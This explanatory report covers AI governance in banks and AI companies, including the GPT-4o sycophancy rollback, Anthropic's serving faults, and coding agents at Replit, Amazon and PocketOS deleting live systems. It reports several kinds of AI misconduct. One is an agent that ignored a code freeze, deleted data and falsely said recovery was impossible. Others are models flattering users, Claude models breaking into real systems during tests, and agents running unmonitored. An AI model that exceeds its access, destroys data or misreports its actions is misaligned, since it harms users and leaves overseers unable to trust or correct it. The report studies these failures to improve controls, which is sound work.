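The American guidance excludes generative and agentic AI in a footnote that calls them "novel and rapidly evolving". It still covers older kinds of AI, such as machine-learning credit scores. Banks have to determine the right controls for the excluded kinds through their own risk management. The OCC bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced the change and the regulators' plan to issue a request for information about banks' use of AI. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, objected that bankers would have to sort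 out for themselves many of the concerns about AI, especially agents.

Examiners were nonetheless asking about AI in routine examinations by June, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. In September, Pape reported in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) that the agencies' umbrella group had published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners.

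In November the OCC (2026) issued a framework to help its own examiners assess generative AI and agents, which it calls "super intelligence", the administration's term. The framework has 16 components, from permitted use to internal audit, and grades risk by what could go wrong, how much authority the bank has given the system, and how closely people supervise it. For example, the OCC says a simple rule-following agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. These criteria are a better test than the one in the April guidance, whose definition of a model leaves out fixed-rule software however much money it can move. But the framework creates no requirements or expectations for banks, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

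American banks therefore have a fairly good idea of what an examiner may ask about a chatbot, but no standard that the chatbot must meet. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks, because they could obstruct oversight of AI-related risks. Detailed rules for agents written in April 2026 might already be out of date. This argument for flexibility is a reason to update the rules often, or to base them on consequences as the OCC's examiners now can, but not a reason to make compliance optional.

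### When the bank rents a general-purpose model

Banks were already commonly buying models from suppliers in 2011, and SR 11-7 covered these too. It called for a bank to ask the supplier for evidence of how the model was built and tested, check that the data used to build it resembled the bank's own customers, and monitor the model's results on its own cases.

A rented language model is harder to govern. Suppose a bank uses one for 40 jobs, including answering customers' questions and summarising loan files. Its output is mostly text, so many of these uses would not have counted as models under the 2011 definition. To cover every use, the inventory would need 40 entries, because testing the summaries reveals little about the answers to customers.

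Validators can't examine the model's design as they would with the car-loan score. The supplier may keep the training data and methods secret, and even full disclosure might not explain why the model gives a particular answer. The supplier also didn't build the model for loan files, so it may have no evidence about that use. The bank can still vary the inputs and compare the results with another model's or with its own staff's work. It can also compare results with real outcomes for tasks that have a right answer, such as reading an applicant's income from a payslip. A person has to read the file to judge a summary, because an accurate summary can still omit an important fact.

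The PSI is calculated from numbers sorted into bands, but a chatbot produces no score. The bank could instead apply the index to the topics customers ask about. If the share of questions about cards, loans and complaints went from 50%, 30% and 20% to 40%, 30% and 30%, the index would again be 0.063. This would alert the bank to a change in demand, but not in the quality of the answers.

Effective challenge is also weaker when a bank rents a model. A validator who finds a fault in the car-loan model can send it back to the bank's own developers. The supplier of a rented model has many other customers and may not fix the fault. The bank can then only restrict its own use of the model or refuse to use it.

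Updates cause the most trouble. SR 11-7 expected banks to validate material changes before using them and to ensure that only approved people could alter a model's code. With a rented model, the supplier controls the code and may change it without the bank's approval. If retesting each of the 40 uses takes five working days, each new version requires 200 days of work, nearly a full year for one person. A supplier that released four versions a year would occupy almost four people full-time. Automated tests would cut this considerably, and tiers would let the bank first retest the uses that could do the most harm.

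Under the OCC's framework, according to Morrison Foerster, examiners may find the older principles instructive, but banks can adapt the scope, frequency and independence of their governance work to how fast a system changes, how much its answers vary and how much it relies on a supplier. Banks may also write down what a system is for, what data and tools it can reach, and when a person must step in. They can do all of this without access to the model's workings.

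A bank can also use the contract to ask for notice of changes and for the right to stay on a fixed version while it tests the next one. But suppliers eventually withdraw old versions, and a small bank has little bargaining power. Since an update can break a working service, the bank should also run a fixed set of its own test cases every day and decide in advance how many failures will make it switch the model off. US regulators proposed new guidance on managing suppliers in September 2026 and gave the public more time to comment in November (Federal Reserve, *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026).

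## Two faulty releases at AI companies

Banks that test their rented models every day do so partly because suppliers can make mistakes. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest suppliers, have described such mistakes in detail. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that flattered users, and withdrew it within days. That summer, three faults in the systems that run Anthropic's Claude models made the models' answers worse, and Anthropic took up to a month to fix the faults. Both companies had tests in place, but OpenAI released its update despite its own testers' doubts, and Anthropic's tests were not sensitive enough to detect the faults.

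### How the GPT-4o update got through

OpenAI put its model GPT-4o into ChatGPT in May 2024 and released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness over the next year. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company makes these updates. Engineers train a base model on examples of good answers and then have it write its own. Several "reward signals" score these answers on qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

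The new version then goes through several checks:

- Offline evaluations measure its performance on fixed sets of questions, including mathematics, coding and conversation.
- Experienced staff spend a long time talking to it, which OpenAI calls "vibe checks".
- Safety evaluations, which can block a launch, look mostly at the harm a malicious user could do. OpenAI also tests answers about suicide and health.
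- A/B tests give the new version to a small number of users and compare their ratings and behaviour with those of other users.

Models that may have dangerous new abilities also undergo red teaming and tests for risks such as cyberattacks. OpenAI measured hallucinations and deception too, but mainly to track progress, so a bad result would not normally have stopped a launch.

The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked good on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

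An example with invented numbers shows how changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering answer 0.6, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings make up 20% of the total score, the honest answer scores higher, at 0.74 to 0.66. At 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.68. Two changes that each add 20 percentage points to the ratings' weight would pass if engineers tested them one at a time, but a model trained with both would learn to flatter.

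The combined model did well in offline evaluations, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. The A/B result was weaker evidence than it appeared, because the measures in OpenAI's A/B tests included thumbs ratings, and behaviour that those ratings had encouraged in training was likely to score well on them.

Some of the staff who talked to the model said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and none explicitly named sycophancy. OpenAI did not test for sycophancy in its release process. This was strange because the company's published rules for its models discourage sycophancy, staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

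OpenAI therefore had to weigh good numbers against its testers' vague unease. It launched the update and later described that decision as "the wrong call". The decision was harder than it looks in hindsight, because a company that cancelled a launch whenever a tester felt uneasy would seldom launch anything. OpenAI has not published how often its testers' doubts turned out to be unfounded. But it could at least have looked more closely when they raised concerns. In US bank regulators' terms, the testers offered a challenge but did not have enough influence to make it effective.

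### Four days in April

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. OpenAI watched early use and feedback for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. The model was validating people's doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the model as endorsing harmful statements. This mattered because OpenAI had 500 million weekly users, many of whom had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. OpenAI admitted that it had not made this use a primary focus of its safety work.

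Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. This reduced the problem without retraining. On Monday, OpenAI began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable.

OpenAI could move so quickly because it still had a complete earlier version and only one recent release to suspect. Users could also see the fault in a single conversation and post it online. Anthropic had a harder task a few months later, because three separate faults overlapped and each affected only some requests.

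### Three faults in the machinery around Claude

Anthropic offers Claude through its own service and through Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms, and runs it on three kinds of chip. Each kind needs its own software, but the answers are supposed to be equally good on all three. According to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), the faults were all in the systems that run the models. The models had not changed, so repeating the tests from their original release might not have found the faults.

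| Fault | Claude models affected | Began | Fix or rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | 5 August | From 4 September |
| Corrupted output | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 25 August | 28 August for Opus, 2 September for Sonnet |
| Faulty choice of words | Haiku 3.5, Opus 3 and possibly Sonnet 4 | 25–26 August | 4 September for Haiku, 12 September for Opus 3 |

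The routing fault sent some ordinary requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming version of Sonnet 4 that could read up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. At first it affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic across servers, which unintentionally sent many more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

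The fault affected users unevenly. Once a conversation had gone to the wrong server, later messages in it were likely to go there too, so some users had a bad experience for hours while others noticed nothing. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong server. On Amazon's platform, the share of misrouted requests never exceeded 0.18%.

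The corruption fault came from a wrong setting on servers that use Google's AI chips. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. A user who asked a question in English might get Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answer, and code might contain obvious mistakes.

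The third fault was the hardest to find. To choose the next token, Claude keeps only the most probable candidates and picks among them. On Google's chips, it found these candidates with a fast, approximate method. A bug in the compiler, the program that translates code for the chip, sometimes made this method return the wrong ones. Engineers had unknowingly masked the bug in December 2024 with a workaround for a related problem. In August they removed the workaround, thinking they had solved that problem, and the compiler bug appeared. Whether it occurred depended on unrelated details, such as which debugging tools were running, so the same request could fail once and then succeed.

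### Why Anthropic's tests and engineers missed them

Anthropic checked changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and released them to a small group of users first. It later said it had relied too heavily on "noisy" evaluations, whose scores vary by chance. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and Claude normally answers 900 correctly. If the routing fault affects 0.8% of requests and spoils half of the answers that would have been right, the score falls by about four, while chance alone typically moves it by nine or ten.

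At 16%, the score would fall by about 72, too much to mistake for chance. But a benchmark can detect this drop only if it runs through the same routing system as customers' requests, and runs again after the routing changes. Anthropic did not do this continuously. Tests can also miss errors because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. If it writes a faulty line of code and then corrects it, a test that checks only the finished program records a success, even though the user waited longer.

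User complaints rose sharply on 29 August. Anthropic knew about the complaints but did not connect them with that day's routine traffic change. The company said that because three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, the reports "didn't point to any single cause" (quoted in InfoQ, 2025).

Privacy rules slowed the diagnosis further. Anthropic limits when its engineers can read users' conversations, particularly those that users have not sent in as feedback. Complaints on social media that Claude had become worse gave the engineers a reason to investigate, but did not include the conversations they needed to examine. The furniture shop in the earlier example faced the same conflict between privacy and diagnosis, though its reviewers could read a weekly sample. Anthropic kept its rules, chose to build tools for examining the feedback that users send in, and asked users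 to send more.

It also promised more sensitive evaluations, which it would run continuously on the systems that serve customers. It added a test for unexpected characters and replaced the approximate method of choosing tokens with an exact one that is slightly less efficient.

A deployer could have found some of this itself. If a bank had sent 200 test questions a day directly to Anthropic's service, one or two a day would have gone to the wrong server in mid-August. At the rate of the worst hour, about 32 would have. A bank that used Claude through Amazon would usually have had none. Two banks using the same model in the same week could therefore have reached opposite but correct conclusions about it.

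### Who could stop a release, and on what evidence

A failed safety evaluation could have blocked OpenAI's April update, but the testers who disliked the model's personality could only advise. OpenAI has not said who made the final decision. At Anthropic, engineers introduced the faults through changes to servers and code that probably did not look like releases. A committee that approves each new model would not have seen the traffic change of 29 August.

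A large service changes too often for a committee to review every such change. A company can instead let engineers make routine changes freely while automated tests run on the live service, and agree in advance what drop in quality will lead it to reverse the latest change. Anthropic promised something close to this. It would not have been enough for OpenAI, because a company has to know what to measure before it can automate the measurement, and nobody had written a test for flattery.

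Both companies gave too much weight to averages. One trusted the ratings of many users over the impressions of a few experts, and the other trusted a steady benchmark over scattered complaints. Complaints do need to be treated with care, because some people will say that a model has become worse even when nobody has changed it. A sudden rise in complaints is therefore better evidence than their number on any one day, and the rise on 29 August coincided with a change that engineers could have undone.

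Reversing the traffic change on 30 August might still have misled Anthropic's engineers. The share of misrouted requests would have fallen back towards 0.8%, but customers would still have seen Thai characters and odd word choices caused by the other two faults, so engineers could easily have concluded that the traffic change was harmless. OpenAI had also combined several changes, but it released them in one version and could remove them all without knowing which had caused the problem. Anthropic had to find each cause before it could roll back the change responsible, which took eight days for the corrupted Sonnet output and about a month for the routing.

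Companies have more formal gates for catastrophic risks, although outsiders disagree about how firm these are. Anthropic sets out its rules in its Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the critic Nathan Calvin objects that the policy's third version drops the company's commitments to slow down or stop on its own if it cannot show that the risk is acceptable. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility and pointed to costly decisions the company had taken anyway, including delaying its Mythos model. The delay is evidence that Anthropic can hold a product back, but customers and regulators cannot count on it doing so again, because the company is free to decide differently.

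### Whether the promises were kept

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to let behaviour problems block a release, even when it could not measure them precisely and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give its testers' impressions more weight, to consider offering volunteers an early trial, and to announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

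OpenAI has kept the promise that is easiest to check. The system card, or safety report, that it published with GPT-5 in August 2025 gave results for sycophancy. On a scale where lower is better, the standard GPT-5 model scored 0.052 and the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145. OpenAI also sampled real conversations and found that sycophancy had fallen by 69% in those with free users and 75% in those with paying users. These are large improvements, though OpenAI designed both measurements. It is much harder to establish whether testers can now stop a launch, because a system card accompanies a model that the company has already decided to release. The best evidence would be a record of launches that OpenAI delayed or cancelled because its testers objected.

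The available evidence on Anthropic from 2026 concerns other parts of its work, where faults still went unnoticed for a long time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real computer systems. The models were taking hacking tests built by an outside partner and had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

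Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a fourth case, from January, which came to light in August while staff were collecting transcripts for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts only after finding this case. An automated first pass picked out 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, and Claude reviewed those and found no other case as serious.

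The company's risk report of August 2026 contains a similar admission. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on it, notes that a gap in one of the classifiers the company uses to help defend against chemical and biological misuse went unnoticed for eleven months. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, also lists an instance of AI agents with access to sensitive resources running unmonitored and unrestricted. These lapses suggest that the company's ability to notice its own mistakes had not improved everywhere, though they don't prove that Anthropic broke its promise to test the quality of Claude's answers continuously.

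METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's risk report on misalignment, the risk that models pursue aims their makers did not intend. Anthropic had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' still limited abilities and less to safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly light and relied only on the company's internal report.

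### What the companies chose to publish

OpenAI and Anthropic wrote their own post-mortems and decided what to include. OpenAI published two. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. It did not mention that testers had doubts or that the company had no test for sycophancy. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post named after OpenAI's second account, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) recalled having criticised the first as "relatively thin". Someone who read only the first account would have thought that OpenAI had made a technical mistake in training, and would not have known that it had also made a poor decision about its testers' warning.

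Anthropic's account changed as well. In early September, the company said in a status notice, quoted in *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025), that the routing fault had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. In its post-mortem about a week later, it gave the peak as 16%. These statements can both be accurate, since the earlier one may describe an average over the month, but a customer who had relied on Claude on 31 August would have wanted the peak figure. Some users had also suspected Anthropic of lowering quality when demand was high. The company insisted in the post-mortem that it never does this, but outsiders cannot easily check the claim.

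Still, both companies published facts that embarrassed them, in enough detail to be useful to others. The larger problem is that published cases cannot show how often releases go wrong. Users had complained loudly about both episodes, so the companies had to give some explanation. A fault that makes answers slightly worse for a month without anyone noticing leads to no complaints and no post-mortem.

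Outside reviewers can correct some of this, depending on their terms. Anthropic had the right to veto METR's October review, but it removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. According to the Japanese news article by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk team that month, and had no veto over their risk analysis. It kept the right to remove confidential information. Anthropic used this right in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that the evidence was missing, so readers know how much they have to take on trust.

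## AI agents that deleted live systems

OpenAI could restore an earlier GPT-4o because it had kept a copy, but an AI agent may delete the only copy of something, which is harder to reverse. Between July 2025 and April 2026, coding agents deleted the live databases of two companies and, according to the Financial Times, interrupted an Amazon cloud service. In all three cases the agent had more access than its task needed. Both companies that lost data got it back, but controls that software engineers used long before AI would probably have prevented the deletions or made them easier to reverse.

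### Replit's shared database

Replit is an online service where people build software by describing what they want to an AI agent, a practice called "vibe coding". In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was using it to build an app. According to an account SaaStr later published, he declared a freeze and told the agent eleven times in capital letters to change nothing, but it kept changing code. On the ninth day, after some database queries came back empty, the agent ran commands that deleted the live database, which held 1,206 executive records and about 1,200 company profiles.

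When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent admitted to running commands without permission, but it also wrongly told him that a rollback would not work. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin then recovered the data manually. The Stack, a technology news site, found that Replit's public beginners' guide already described a rollback that also reversed changes to the database. SaaStr says the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on rollbacks. Lemkin told Fortune that the lesson was to challenge a statement like the agent's instead of relying on it.

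The freeze failed because it was only an instruction in a conversation. The software did not enforce it, and SaaStr says Replit offered no way to make it do so. The other cause was that the test version and the live app shared a database, which Lemkin had not realised, so an experiment in the test version could destroy real records.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and, according to NDTV, promised a refund and an investigation. Within days, Replit began giving each app separate test and live databases. It also improved its restore function and started work on a mode that lets users plan with the agent without it changing anything. SaaStr welcomed these steps but doubted that a planning mode would enforce a real freeze.

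Replit now separates the test and live databases more strictly. According to its documentation, the agent cannot modify the live database and reads live data only from a read-only copy. But changes the agent makes to the structure of the test database, such as removing a column, still reach the live one when the user publishes the app. Replit flags changes that could remove data, lets the user try them on a copy, and applies them only after the user approves. This design is sensible, but many customers use Replit because they don't program, and they may not understand what they are approving.

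### The interruption at Amazon

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had caused a 13-hour interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, in mid-December 2025. The newspaper relied on four people familiar with the matter, according to The Decoder. Engineers had let Kiro make certain changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", according to a Reuters summary in The Standard. Gizmodo reports that Kiro's changes usually need approval from two people, but this time Kiro had the permissions of the engineer it was working with, which were broad enough to skip that step.

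Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions. Amazon called it brief, without giving a duration, and said no customers had enquired about it. It also denied the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS.

The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because Amazon did not deny that Kiro had made the change. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer had been using a role with "broader permissions than expected", and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts. If so, either somebody approved the deletion or somebody had configured Kiro not to ask. One of the newspaper's sources, a senior employee, said that engineers had let the agent work "without intervention", which supports the second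 possibility, and called the outages "entirely foreseeable".

Afterwards AWS required a peer to review and approve access to production, the live systems that customers use. The Stack pointed out that Amazon did not say who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by an agent. If a peer reviews the engineer's access once and the agent then inherits it, nobody has reviewed what the agent will do.

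### Nine seconds at PocketOS

The best-documented later case is from April 2026. PocketOS, which supplies software to car rental businesses, was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the agent ran into an obstacle during a routine task in PocketOS's test environment. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider, but the volume held the live database.

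Railway explained the incident in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent had found an access token, a kind of stored password, on the user's machine. Railway offers tokens limited to a single project, but this one covered the user's entire account. Railway admitted that its design had made the broadest token the easiest to create.

Railway's protections also depended on how a request arrived. A person who deleted a volume through the website had 48 hours to undo it, but a request sent directly to Railway's servers, as the agent's was, deleted the volume at once.

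The backups seemed to be gone too. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, said they were on the same volume as the live data, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. Railway says the deletion made the backups look unavailable, and that it keeps further copies offsite in case of disaster. Crane announced on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data. By then PocketOS had started to rebuild its records by hand, and the disruption had lasted more than 30 hours, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*.

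Railway (2026) then extended the 48-hour delay to requests from programs. A deleted volume can therefore be recovered if somebody notices within two days. The delay would not help if an agent overwrote records inside a volume without deleting it.

### Which controls were missing

The table compares the incidents on six ordinary controls. "Least privilege" means giving each person or program only the access its task requires.

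| Control | Replit, July 2025 | Amazon, December 2025 | PocketOS, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Absent: the agent could delete live data | Weak: the engineer's role was too broad, and Kiro inherited it | Absent: the token covered the whole account |
| Separate environments | Absent: one database for testing and live use | Kiro could change a live service directly | Present, but the token worked in both |
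| A second person's approval | Absent: the freeze was only an instruction | Normally required, but reportedly skipped | Absent for requests from programs |
| Backups tested by restoring | The data was recoverable, but the customer learned this only afterwards | No reported data loss | Copies existed, but the customer could not see them |
| A log | The customer relied on the agent's own account | Amazon wrote an internal review but did not publish it | Railway could identify the exact request |
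| A named owner | Nobody had checked which database the test version used | Not made public | Nobody had limited or withdrawn the token |

Least privilege is the most important of the six because it would have stopped all three agents, whatever instructions they had. It is also easy to get wrong. By Railway's account, nobody decided to give the PocketOS agent access to production. The agent had that access because it could use whatever was stored on the machine it ran on. The Freedom of the Press Foundation, however, attributes the incident partly to a decision to grant the access.

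Separate environments give little protection if one password opens both. Organisations also have to check that the separation is real. In a hacking test that was supposed to be closed, for example, Claude models reached other companies' systems.

A team cannot count on a backup it has never tried to restore. One practice restore would reveal two limits on recovery in Replit, for example. According to its current page on checkpoints and rollbacks, a rollback leaves the database unchanged unless the user selects an extra option, and it never restores the live database, which has a separate procedure. A customer who relied on a rollback in an emergency would get the old code back but not the lost records. The Core plan keeps only seven days of history for the live database, according to Replit's *Data recovery*, so a customer who found the damage on the tenth day could not use it to recover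 the lost records.

### Could a person have done the same?

Amazon argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with manual work. It called the agent's involvement a coincidence and said its AI tools are no more prone to mistakes than people, according to LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers.

The first part is true, since people and conventional software also delete things by mistake. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that a much larger AWS outage disrupted Reddit, Roblox and Snapchat in October 2025, and that Amazon blamed a bug in its automation software. A year later, reports spread that an AI agent had deleted a season of a Swedish reality show weeks before its premiere. *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season* (Prada, 2026) reports that the broadcaster, TV4, denied this and blamed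 human error and a failed backup. The loss, which was worse than any of the three above and apparently involved no agent, forced a complete re-edit and delayed the show until 2027.

Amazon is also right that a narrower role would have stopped both the engineer and Kiro. But its argument that a person could have made the same mistake does not show that a person was as likely to make it.

Suppose people and agents both make a destructive mistake once in 10,000 actions. An engineer who takes 50 actions a day would make one about every 200 working days, while an agent that takes 2,000 would make one every five days. Even if Amazon's claim about error rates is correct, the company would still need stronger controls for agents than for people.

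The speed of deletion also matters. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes an alleged case involving the coding agent Claude Code. At that rate, a developer who stopped the deletion after ten seconds would already have lost about 4,700 files. At PocketOS, a single request did the damage, so there was no chance to interrupt it partway through.

Agents may also lack the judgement that makes it acceptable to give people broad permissions. A senior engineer can have access to hundreds of live systems and leave nearly all of them alone. Abdelwahab argues that a person knows "production" differs from a test environment even when the software treats them alike, whereas an agent may not. A person who makes a serious mistake usually stops and asks for help, but an agent tends to continue and may make things worse. Railway has an interest in this explanation because it shifts attention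 from its own lack of a delay on deletions, but the explanation fits the PocketOS case, in which the agent deleted a volume to solve an unrelated problem.

An agent that has deleted a database may also give a fluent but false technical explanation of why it can't be restored, which a human colleague seldom does. Lemkin could have lost his data if he had believed for longer the Replit agent's false claim that it couldn't be restored. The agent's explanation that it had "panicked" is no more reliable, because a model can produce a plausible reason for an action whether or not that reason played any part. Investigators therefore need a log that the agent can't write to.

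### How companies limit agents now

Most of the companies' newer controls don't depend on the agent following instructions, so they limit the damage even if it misreads one. Replit removed its agent's ability to write to live data. Railway delays deletion and now offers AI tools a connection with short-lived tokens and a fixed list of permitted actions. Railway's own agent has to show the user destructive changes for review before making them.

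Human approval is weaker when companies require it for every action. If an agent proposes 300 actions a day and each takes a minute to check, the reviewer needs five hours and will soon approve them without reading. If only three of those actions could delete or overwrite live data, and only those three need approval, the reviewer can spend ten minutes on each and finish in half an hour.

The reviewer also needs information that did not come from the agent. Amazon's retail website, which is separate from AWS, had several serious outages in early March 2026. According to Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In the incident that involved AI tools, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The engineer was in control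 but relied on the agent, and a second reviewer who consulted the same wiki might have accepted the same advice.

An internal Amazon document originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, but somebody deleted the reference before the meeting about them. A senior vice president wrote that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established and announced "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site. Amazon denied that it had introduced new approval requirements for engineers who use AI. But it has said publicly that its systems let a user error "have broader impact than it should have" (Fortune, 2026), a description that fits all the incidents in this section.

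Incentives can work against such controls, because managers can meet a target for AI use without checking any permissions. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* reports that Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI at least once a week.

There is little evidence on how well organisations limit their agents, apart from survey ratings such as McKinsey's. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker, but Cyera sells products to control agents, and a count of cases doesn't show how often agents fail. Companies could produce better evidence by recording the requests their controls block. If an agent tried to delete live data twelve times in a year and its permissions stopped it every time, the company would know that the risk was real and that the control had worked.

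## The people who do the work

The people who limit an agent's permissions, test a sepsis alert or object to a launch need time, knowledge and enough authority to be heard. Interview studies suggest that more of them now have official roles and established procedures than in 2019. But many still report too few colleagues, too little training and managers who put launches first. Two Oxford researchers followed an audit of AI ethics from inside the drug maker AstraZeneca, and theirs is one of the most detailed accounts from a single company.

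### AstraZeneca's audit

Mökander and Floridi observed AstraZeneca for 12 months for *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (2022). They attended weekly meetings, read working documents and interviewed 18 people for one to two hours each. The company had about 76,000 employees. In November 2020, its board had published principles for the ethical use of data and AI, covering privacy, transparency, fairness, accountability and human oversight. Each business area could decide how to apply them. Headquarters provided a document that turned the principles into requirements, an online playbook, an advisory service and a board to review high-risk uses.

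In late 2021 a professional services firm audited AstraZeneca's AI governance against the company's own principles. The firm assessed the overall governance structure, then looked in depth at selected projects that built or used AI. The auditors interviewed managers and developers and read documents, but they did not examine any model's code, data or output. One employee objected, "I don't see what this has to do with AI?" This method could establish whether AstraZeneca had sensible procedures and followed them, but not whether, for example, the software that ranks reports of drug side effects was missing serious ones.

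The AstraZeneca audit took 14 weeks and about 2,000 hours of work, or little more than one person-year. About four full-time staff also coordinated AI governance across the company during 2020 and 2021, which makes about eight person-years if they worked on it for both years. AstraZeneca spent over six months writing the principles and another year spreading them, but staff in some parts of the company still hadn't heard of the requirements document when the auditors arrived.

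Staff disagreed about what counted as AI. Internal auditors wanted a broad definition so that no risk went unnoticed, while some managers and statisticians feared new paperwork for methods they had used for years. After many meetings, the company gave up on a precise definition and listed examples instead. The rules covered an automated test that assigned patients to groups in a clinical trial, but not a standard statistical test in a data analysis.

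Examples help a manager to classify one project, but they don't produce a complete list of systems. A bank examiner would have started from such a list, the model inventory. AstraZeneca had none, so the auditors depended on the business to suggest projects for the in-depth reviews. A unit could leave out a weak project, on purpose or because nobody there thought of it as AI.

The units also understood risk differently. Researchers who worked with patient data thought of harm to patients, while sales staff thought of money and contracts. Mökander and Floridi recommended checking legal compliance against one standard and adapting the open-ended questions about risk to each unit. *Challenges and Best Practices in Corporate AI Governance* (Mökander, Sheth and colleagues, 2022), a later paper written with three AstraZeneca employees, instead emphasises that a multinational can put every unit through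 the same kind of risk audit and let managers justify their local choices. Laws differ between countries, so the company can't always check every unit against the same rules.

Both papers say the same requirements should apply to AI a company buys and AI it builds, because managers could otherwise escape the rules by outsourcing a risky project. But a requirement does not give the buyer access to the supplier's data. By the time the auditors asked how one system had been trained, a participant had already tried and failed to get the data from the outside partner.

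The hardest question was whether anything had improved. The auditors avoided yes-or-no checklists and asked, for instance, what evidence would show that a system was fair. These discussions were useful, but a company can't easily compare them from one year to the next. Mökander and Floridi did not try to measure the audit's effect on the AI systems, so their study does not show whether 2,000 hours of work made any system safer. They did see managers telling their teams about the principles because an audit was coming. One employee worried that the team was preparing for the audit and losing sight of its purpose.

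AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctoral studentship, which is a reason for some caution about the study's favourable conclusions. There is less reason for caution about the reported difficulties, because the company had no obvious interest in publicising them.

### Responsibility without authority

AstraZeneca's governance staff had a published policy and support from the board, but many people in similar jobs have had neither. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) draws on interviews in late 2019 with 26 people who worked on responsible AI at 19 organisations, most of them in the United States. Eleven did this work as volunteers on top of their official jobs, and 14 worked alone. Volunteers had trouble getting credit for it in performance reviews, because their employers mostly rewarded work that brought in revenue, and preventing harm produces no sales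 or clicks. Some interviewees had left their organisations by October 2020.

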